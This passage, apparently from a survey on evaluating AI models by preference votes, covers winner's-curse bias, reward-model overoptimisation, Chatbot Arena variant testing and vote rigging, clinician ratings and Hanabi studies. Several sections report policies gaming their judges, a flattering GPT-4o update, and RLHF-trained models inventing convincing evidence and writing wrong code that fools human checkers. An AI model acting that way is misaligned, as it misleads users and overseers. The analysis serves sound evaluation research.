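The saving is therefore large only when the judge matches individual labels well and its verdicts are much cheaper than human ones. Chi and colleagues' judge, with 69.1% agreement, would save little. Judges miss individual labels partly because people disagree with each other, as GDPval's experts often did. Even a judge that always predicted the majority view would miss many individual labels.

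Han and Kim cite a stricter limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2025 that if the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, correcting its bias can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. At best, 400 labels plus the judge would be as informative as 800 labels alone. The limit applies to many of the cases developers care about most, since the newest checkpoint is often at least as capable as any available judge.

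The correction also applies only to the pair of checkpoints that people labelled. A judge that overrates A by five points against B may underrate it against C, so a shortlist of three needs labels for all three pairs. The developer has to choose the labelled cases at random. If people label only the cases where the judge was unsure, they will measure its bias on hard cases, and applying that correction to all 10,000 will give the wrong answer.

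## Correcting for candidates trained or picked to win

The top policy in a ranking is usually worse than its score suggests. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high by luck. A policy can learn in training to please the judge that scores it without getting any better. On a public leaderboard, people with a stake in the result can also interfere with the votes. Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for the other two problems if they come from the same judge or from the people who interfered.

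### Luck in the top score

Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model, each with a true score of 1,200, and measures each score with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 1,215, or 15 points above its true score. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

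| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the top score, standard error 10 | Standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants. Halving it takes four times as many votes per variant.

Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the measurement error, the top scorer of ten variants will score about 22 points above the average variant, and about 11 of those points will be real. In general, the real share of the lead is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true scores and e is the standard error. Picking the top scorer is still the best choice, but its score overstates the gain.

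The remedy is to measure the winner again on fresh comparisons and report only the new score. The new votes played no part in the selection, so the new score is as likely to be too low as too high. Pooling them with an equal number of old votes would leave half the bias. The developer also shouldn't compare the winner's new score with the runner-up's old one, because the second-highest score among ten equal variants is about 10 points too high on average. If the choice is still open, the developer should measure the top few again. Picking the best of three equal variants on the new votes brings back a bias of about 8 points, so an accurate final score requires another round of fresh votes.

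*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tests a correction that needs no new data. It uses a bootstrap to estimate how much each place on a benchmark leaderboard overstates the model's score, then subtracts that amount. To check this, the researchers randomly split each benchmark's tasks in two, ranked and adjusted the models on one half, and compared the adjusted scores with those on the other half. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the adjustment broadly corrected the bias across the leaderboard. However, ranking on only half the tasks increases the bias to about 1.4 times that of the full ranking.

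### Training against the judge

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect judge. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

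They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, with the proxy choosing among the n answers. They measured how far each method moved the policy from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the fitted curves for the gain in gold score were

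best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, with a gain of 1. This corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gain of only 0.75, although the proxy scores those answers higher. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

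The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early.

The winner's curse again explains part of the gap between proxy and gold. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed share of every gain in the proxy's score is real, as with the ten variants. But such noise can't make the gold score fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

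Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make this argument formally in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model learns from the starting policy's answers, so it becomes less accurate as training changes the policy. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited comparisons of the old answers won't fix this. As the policy trains, they retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, using importance weights to match the current policy. This improved the trained policies on summarisation and chatbot tasks without new labels, though the weights have the same weakness as in off-policy evaluation.

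### What later work changes

The 2022 curves came from GPT-3-era models and are now mainly of historical interest, but the basic pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, even though they don't use a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They also derived a limit on the gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K:

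gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so a policy that learns only from them can't beat the best suitable answer among those. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number, which is also why the best of 50 variants in the table above is only slightly more overrated than the best of 27.

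As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly in line with √(log M), which increases by only about 40% over this 500-fold range. The exact shape is uncertain because log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy, but M and √M fitted far worse. A developer with few comparisons should therefore stop optimising early, and collecting more will raise the highest achievable score only slowly. The preferences still came from a model rather than from people, and the tests didn't include policy training.

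Optimising against a flawed judge can make quality rise and then fall, but quality can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The result depends on whether the judge's mistakes favour the behaviour that training finds. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every score. Its scores are wrong, but it still ranks candidates correctly, so optimising against it does no harm. A developer therefore can't use the 2022 formulas to decide when to stop optimising without measuring quality separately.

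This damage has appeared in recent training runs. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy earned rewards for meeting a list of written criteria. Its gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score climbed to 72%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned separate rewards for searching, citing sources and using the right format. The agent's training reward reached about 0.50, while its share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

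*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports three early checkpoints of a legal reasoning model:

| Training step | Proxy reward | True accuracy on 84 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

A developer who chose by proxy reward would pick the last checkpoint, which is the worst of the three, with a regret of about 17 percentage points. Each accuracy figure is imprecise because it is based on only 84 cases, but the decline continued. On a larger set of 320 examples, the fully trained model got 141 answers wrong that it had got right before training, and got only four right that it had got wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

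When a policy is trained against a judge, the judge's mistakes accumulate in one direction instead of cancelling out, usually more so in later checkpoints. The judge used in training therefore shouldn't be the only basis for choosing a checkpoint. It can help remove obvious failures, but the final choice needs evidence that training didn't use, such as human votes, verified answers or a judge built from different data and a different base model. Choosing once among 20 checkpoints selects for this second judge's mistakes far less than thousands of training steps would. But if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the second judge's scores are high enough, that judge becomes a training target too.

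A rising gold score isn't enough either. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robot policies whose success rate rose during training while one kind of failure became more common. Both measurements came from the simulator, not the reward model. An average would have hidden the increase in failures, so the developer has to count serious failures separately.

### Private variants and shared data on Chatbot Arena

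A policy can also learn to please human judges, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o overly flattering. On a public arena, companies can train on what voters like and pick the variant that wins the most votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Chatbot Arena using data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. It found that some companies tested several variants under anonymous labels and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants in one month shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025, and academic labs tested none.

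To test the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was noise. That is right, but a company can exploit this noise by submitting several copies and publishing the highest score.

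The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it but gave two inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and one of about 50 points from twenty. If scores are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The operators objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Their own simulation, with 50 tests and 3,000 votes, found a bias of about 11 points. A rough calculation supports the operators. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high.

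The 11-point effect is almost as large as the gap between second and seventh place in the data that Neuhof and Benjamini analysed, although LMArena called it minimal. The bias shrinks as new votes come in, as the operators point out.

Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also distinguishes a variant that got lucky from one that voters prefer. They argue that benchmarks are partly for finding the better variant, and that no statistical correction should remove that gain. This is a fair defence of testing, but it doesn't make the comparison between companies equal. Unlike a company that submits one model, a company that tries 27 variants on Arena's voters can find the one that suits them best. The ranking then partly measures how well each company has adapted to these voters. LMArena denied favouring anyone and said that any company could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed.

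Companies also receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Earlier prompts can help a company win later votes because visitors repeat some of them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

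To test how much this training helps, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. They measured each version's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, where an AI judge compares answers to a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, and its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
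|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%, but general knowledge didn't improve. LMArena objected that no people voted in this experiment, so the gain isn't evidence about Arena itself. The objection is a reason not to apply the exact figure to Arena, but the result is still good evidence that a model can improve on Arena-style prompts without becoming more knowledgeable.

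Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Arena now sells evaluations to AI labs and other companies, and the annualised revenue from this business is $100 million, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*.

### Llama 4 and the later rules

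In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had labelled experimental took second place on the arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many users assumed it was the version they could download, but Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen. Fresh votes on the experimental version wouldn't have fixed this, because they would have measured its popularity more precisely while users were getting a different policy.

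In its March 2024 policy, LMSYS, the group that then ran the arena, already limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use (LMSYS, 2024). The policy in force in October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, goes further. A company that releases a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it isn't. Companies must also keep a listed model available for at least 30 days, up from two weeks in 2024.

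Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three per company. Arena adopted neither proposal. Companies can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. If a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, LMArena proposed a threshold of 2,000 fresh votes when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. If the site keeps 2,000 older votes in the fit, adding 2,000 fresh ones removes only half of the bias, so the label works best if the final score uses only fresh votes.

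Arena has also changed how it presents models. The April 30, 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let companies choose a system prompt for a public model and mentioned showing new and leading models more often. The October version omits both but still allows adjustments for user experience.

### Interference with the votes

A few unusual votes can change the leader by accident, so someone can also change it by choosing votes deliberately. Huang and colleagues' search only removed votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended it to reversing and adding votes, stopping when the changes reached 5% of the votes.

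| Platform | Total votes | Removed | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 6 | 21–22 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 | Leader unchanged |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 | Leader unchanged |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | Leader unchanged |

Reversing a vote has the largest effect because it removes a win from one model and gives it to the other. The numbers are upper limits because the search doesn't always find the smallest set. On three of the five platforms, Huang and colleagues found smaller sets of votes to remove.

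An outsider normally can't remove or reverse other people's votes or choose which models appear. Studies that simulate outsiders more realistically find that manipulation takes more votes, but still a manageable number. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that adding hundreds of votes to a record of about 1.7 million could raise a model's rank. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), moving a model by one place took fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving the fifth-placed model up four places took 3,127, but the lowest-ranked model considered needed only 381 because it had fewer votes already. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) estimates that a gain of two or three places takes less than 2% of all votes. With up to about 10% of the votes, 11 models could enter the top ten.

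The best-supported defence is to report a tie when two models' scores are too close to separate. Oyarhoseini and colleagues counted the changes needed to make two neighbouring models swap places, and the changes needed to put the lower one far enough ahead that their confidence intervals did not overlap. The second took about 13 times as many changes on average. For example, swapping 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena took 1 reversed vote, while separating their intervals took 12. Twelve votes is still very few, so reporting ties helps against small-scale interference but not against a determined group.

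Random pairing and hidden names provide some protection, because a person who wants to help one model has to go through many comparisons that don't include it. Operators can look for suspicious patterns in this activity. The vote-rigging study tested several defences and concluded that arenas need stronger ones. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that when a few votes have a large influence, operators should delay the update, collect more comparisons or report the result more cautiously, but they didn't test how well this would work. A developer running a private evaluation can avoid most of the problem by recruiting known judges.

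The way a leaderboard combines results also affects how easily a developer can game it. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to include in training to put a given model first. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks when the leaderboard averaged scores and 22 when it averaged win rates. Win rates are harder to game because they ignore the size of a victory, whereas a very high score on a few tasks can greatly raise an average score. For the same reason, win rates give little weight to a rare disaster.

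## Checking the ranking against outcomes that can be measured

Fresh votes from honest judges can still put the wrong policy first, because judges may favor something other than what the deployer needs. Developers can often measure part of the true objective even when nobody can measure all of it. For example, they can check whether an answer is correct, whether advice would harm a patient or whether a robot finished its task. They can then test whether the votes predict these results on the same outputs that people compared.

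The measurement should be independent of the votes. It could come from an automatic test, or from experts who have more time than the judges had and don't know how the judges voted. RoboArena's oracle check lacked this independence, since the same evaluators supplied the votes and the scores.

Judges who always recognise the better outcome can still rank the policies wrongly. Suppose policies A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Judges always choose the correct answer when only one is correct. When both answers are right or both are wrong, they choose B's 55% of the time because they like its style.

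| Questions | Number | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is correct | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Only B is correct | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Both right or both wrong | 800 | 360 | 440 |
| Total | 1,000 | 480 | 520 |

B wins the vote, although A gives 40 more correct answers. As with AI judges, the developer has to check the order of the policies as well as the choices on single pairs. Shipping B has a regret of four percentage points of accuracy. Whether B's style is worth that loss depends on how the policy will be used, and the developer can't determine this from the votes.

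### Clinicians' preferences and safety ratings

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, tested whether clinicians prefer the safer of two medical answers. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 language models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The 9,236 prompts covered 76 specialties and ranged from short factual questions to descriptions of patients. The team had reached a similar conclusion from 18,685 comparisons in an earlier workshop paper, *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*.

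Clinicians also scored answers from −2 to 2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 means that the answer has notable problems and could mislead, and −2 means that it is dangerous or seriously misleading. Elhassan and colleagues count both as failures. They give results for 12 of the 13 models, listed here in order of preference:

| Model | Bradley-Terry score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Failures on heart-trace images |
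|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | – |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | 37.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | 37.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | 34.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | – |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | 40.3% |
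| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | 53.3% |

The most preferred model had a harmlessness failure rate 10.8 percentage points higher than that of the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its lead in preference was only 0.09, which corresponds to winning about 52% of the time, and the two models' confidence intervals overlapped. A hospital choosing between them would have good reason to consider Gemini 2.5 Flash first.

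Across all the models, the relation between preference and safety is much less clear. Elhassan and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the 12 rows above don't reproduce it. With the most preferred model in position 1, the correlation between position and failure rate in those rows is about 0.06, and adding the missing thirteenth model could only move it to between −0.16 and 0.27. It is also unclear how to read the sign of the reported figure. A correlation of −0.64 means that preferred models fail more often if it was calculated from positions, but less often if it was calculated from Bradley-Terry scores.

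The appendix doesn't explain the discrepancy. Different analyses may have used different subsets of the data. A separate breakdown by prompt length gives harmlessness failure rates of 22% for short prompts and 37% for long ones, yet no model in the table fails more than 18% of the time. Until the team explains the discrepancy, the −0.64 is not usable evidence. The 0.06 also depends heavily on GPT-OSS, rising to 0.38 without it.

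A larger problem is that the models handled different mixes of tasks. Only five of the listed models interpreted electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity), and they have the five highest accuracy failure rates in the table. Clinicians judged 86.9% of all electrocardiogram answers inaccurate, so including this task would make any model look worse.

Preference votes are less affected because both models in a comparison answer the same prompt. Suppose model A fails on 5% of text questions and 80% of heart traces, while model B fails on 10% and 90%. A is better at both, but if heart traces make up 30% of A's tasks and none of B's, A's overall failure rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 80% = 27.5%, compared with B's 10%. A could deservedly win most comparisons and still appear more dangerous in a table of averages. Elhassan and colleagues warn against reading their table as a direct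 comparison of the models' safety.

### What the clinicians' votes followed

Comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids this problem. Elhassan and colleagues had complete data on both answers for 5,168 comparisons, including ratings from the clinician who cast the vote. They report how often the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one, which they call the contradiction rate, and how often it scored no higher. The other shares below can be calculated from those two figures.

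| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

When the two answers differed in harmlessness, 93% of the clinicians' votes went to the one they had rated safer. For accuracy, it was 97%. The agreement is much closer than the paper's title suggests. However, a clinician who has decided that an answer is better may rate it higher on everything, which would exaggerate the agreement between votes and ratings. Ratings from a second group of clinicians would have been a stronger test.

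The equal scores matter more for the ranking. In about 42% of comparisons, clinicians rated the answers equally harmless, so something else decided the vote, as in the 800 questions above. In 19.8%, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the available safety criteria. Preferring the clearer of two safe answers is reasonable, but the vote also produced a winner if both answers were dangerous. The published figures don't separate these cases.

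To find out what predicts the votes, the researchers fitted logistic regressions on three groups of features. They measured each fit by McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 1 − ℓ/ℓ₀, where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the fitted model and ℓ₀ is that of a coin toss. A value of 0 means the model predicts no better than a coin toss, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The last column converts the pseudo-R² to the probability that the model typically assigned to the clinician's actual choice.

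| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusing or referring the patient elsewhere | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features slightly outweigh safety, but the two groups overlap heavily, since their separate values add up to far more than the 0.731 for all the features together. Completeness is also more than a surface feature in medicine, because an answer about chest pain that leaves out when to call an ambulance is unsafe. The pattern held in several specialties, most strongly in urology, where length, clarity and completeness accounted for two thirds of the explained preference. Refusals and referrals were rare, so the data provide little evidence of how clinicians would treat a more cautious model.

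The researchers then built a safety-adjusted ranking. They reversed a clinician's vote if the clinician had scored the other answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy, then fitted the Bradley-Terry model again. Several models that were more cautious moved up. In the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, this rule would reverse at most about 6% of the votes, but that can be enough to reorder models with similar scores.

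The adjustment removes open contradictions, but it counts a reversed vote the same whether the preferred answer was slightly less accurate or potentially fatal. It also reverses a vote for the safer answer if that answer was slightly less accurate, and it leaves votes between two equally dangerous answers unchanged. A deployer would learn more if the preference ranking were reported alongside every model's failure rates on the same prompts.

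Those rates should come from the deployer's own kind of work. Clinicians found a failure of harmlessness or accuracy in 38.2% of pathology answers but 0.5% of endocrinology answers. They found none in general surgery, but they rated only 41 answers there, so the true rate could still be around 7%. The ratings are expert judgments of written answers, and the study didn't follow any patients.

### Hanabi and teammates that people dislike

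In games, the measured outcome is less open to dispute because the rules define the score. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players try to build five coloured piles in ascending order. In a two-player game, each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and the players can communicate only through a limited number of hints. The team scores between 0 and 25.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games with each of two AI teammates. SmartBot followed rules written by a programmer, while Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Scores with the two teammates did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and felt they understood it better.

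Some people preferred SmartBot even though they did much worse with it. Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Experienced players disliked Other-Play most. One player complained that it threw away cards after receiving hints about them, and some stopped trying to work with it.

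The small study did not settle whether people simply dislike learned agents. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, repeated the comparison with eight bots and 241 people, who each played four games with each of two bots. Some learned bots received the highest ratings this time, which rules out a general dislike of them. The researchers added up the answers to six questions about teamwork and correlated the total with objective measures of each bot's play. One bot made random moves, which was so unusual that they calculated the correlations with and without it.

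| Objective measure | All bots | Without the random bot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the human player | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with other kinds of bot | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of moves | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How well a move predicts the partner's next move | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Rate of discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

A correlation of 0.20 means that the score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in people's ratings. Variety of moves accounted for more, but only after the researchers removed the random bot, whose moves were the most varied. Siu and colleagues point out that variety could be unwelcome in other work, such as on an assembly line, where people might want a teammate that always does the same thing.

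These correlations use individual ratings, and two people can rate the same bot very differently. That lowers the correlation even if the bots' average ratings follow their scores exactly. The study is therefore good evidence that the score doesn't predict how much one person will like a teammate, but weaker evidence about whether it predicts the ranking of the bots. Most of the measures also have only one value per bot, so the apparent advantage of one measure over another is based on only seven or eight bots.

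Players could press a button whenever the bot's last move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed a play, 43% concerned a card already known to be unplayable. Such plays made up about 1% of moves or less when the bots played one another. Of the presses that followed a discard, 13% concerned a card known to be playable. People noticed these rare mistakes, which an average score can hide if the bot recovers, so human preference adds information about the quality of play here.

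At other times, the players' preference may be mistaken. A teammate can make a move that looks foolish but helps the team ten turns later. In a 2016 Go match, commentators first took AlphaGo's best-known move for a mistake. To tell the two cases apart, a developer can explain the bot's reasoning to the players, show them how the move turned out, and let them play more games. If they come to like the bot, they probably disliked it earlier because they misunderstood it. If they understand it and still dislike it, the score leaves out something they want, such as a predictable partner.

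How much the dislike matters also depends on the purpose. Someone who plays for fun has no reason to accept an unpleasant partner for two more points. In a medical team, two fewer misdiagnoses would outweigh considerable annoyance, unless it made the doctors ignore the system. Three games are too few to show whether people would eventually give up on a capable teammate. Developers can measure the experience of cooperation separately. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires for this, partly from a study in which 94 people played Hanabi with a human, a rule-based bot and a learned bot.

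### Training for approval and human error

The way a policy was trained can also make people's judgment worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on the predictions of a reward model, makes wrong answers harder to detect.

In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. The researchers used two reward models for this task, one trained on Arena votes and the other on judgments of this kind of question. In a programming task, the reward depended on passing the two easiest of a program's tests, which imitated the simple tests people tended to write. Then 35 people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges assessed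 one output at a time and didn't know whether the model had produced it before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

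Correctness hardly improved in any of the three experiments. A developer who ranked the two checkpoints by approval would have picked the trained one each time and gained almost no accuracy. The last two columns cover only questions that both checkpoints got wrong, so the trained one didn't face harder questions.

The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds on average compared with 540 for the original model's, and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed every test the judges wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's, yet the judge accepted it. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

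In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the training code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy could rarely work out the right answer. The reward models received none of the story, so they could score an argument only on how persuasive it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

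They then repeated the experiment with the reward model based on general preferences, but gave both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain depended on having the full story.

In a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers argued that shortened inputs are common in practice. They also said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people in a hurry can't check a long source either. Their original paper mentions neither choice and presents the training as standard practice.

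The replication undermines the claim that ordinary training on preferences leads people to approve more wrong answers. The finding that the judges in 2024 did so still stands, since Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They also tested only one of the three experiments, although they found that about 30% of the programming problems were cut short too. The 2024 experiments are better evidence of what happens when a policy can't find the right answer and earns its reward by sounding right. Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened outside the laboratory, in products trained on users' reactions.

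### When preference follows the outcome

The reading experiments differ most clearly in whether the reward model could check an answer. Optimising for predicted preference also improved accuracy when the reward model had the full story, but without the story it could reward only style and plausibility. Similarly, in the clinical study, the correlation between the models' preference scores and their accuracy was 0.62 for short answers but 0.01 for long ones. This may be because longer answers are harder to check, but they also contained more errors, and with about a dozen models the difference could partly be chance.

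Preference is also more reliable when outcomes differ greatly, as they did between BASALT's human experts and its random agent. If neighbouring checkpoints are equally correct on most prompts, even careful experts will base most of their votes on style.

The link between preference and outcome can also weaken during training, as the policy learns what its judge rewards. A developer who checked preferences against outcomes on an early checkpoint should therefore repeat the check on the final one.

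An experiment can show how much the judges' lack of information or time affects a ranking. The developer randomly gives half of the judges extra help, such as the source document, the official test results or ten more minutes, and has both groups compare the same outputs. If the judges with help favor the more accurate policy more often than the others do, the others were missing errors. If both groups rank the policies the same way, the judges with help may value something that the accuracy measure omits, and the developer can look for it in their written reasons.

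### Whether the ranking holds on new tasks

A ranking can match measured outcomes on the test prompts and still fail on the deployer's tasks. Predictive validity is the correlation between the order of policies on the tasks used to rank them and their order on new tasks. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that it should guide the choice of AI agents, instead of the average score on a fixed benchmark. Their examples are agents that help to maintain industrial equipment, and they propose three tests:

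- **Held-out tasks.** Rank the agents on a random part of the benchmark and check the order on the rest. This is the easiest test to pass.
- **A different kind of task.** Rank the agents on five of the benchmark's six subsets and test them on the sixth. An order based partly on cooling systems, for example, may not hold for hydraulic pumps.
- **Altered wording.** Rephrase the requests, rename the equipment, shift the dates or add irrelevant details, without changing what the agent has to do.

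Patel and colleagues would accept that ordinary rankings generalise well enough if the rank correlation is 0.85 or higher on at least two of the tests, which they haven't run yet. Their main evidence comes from a 2025 competition with 149 teams, in which organisers scored agents on public tasks and then on hidden ones. For planning, the Spearman correlation between the public and hidden rankings was 0.69 across 20 teams. For carrying out tasks, it was −0.13 across 13 teams, with an interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. The planning order partly held, but the result for carrying out tasks is too uncertain to show whether that order held.

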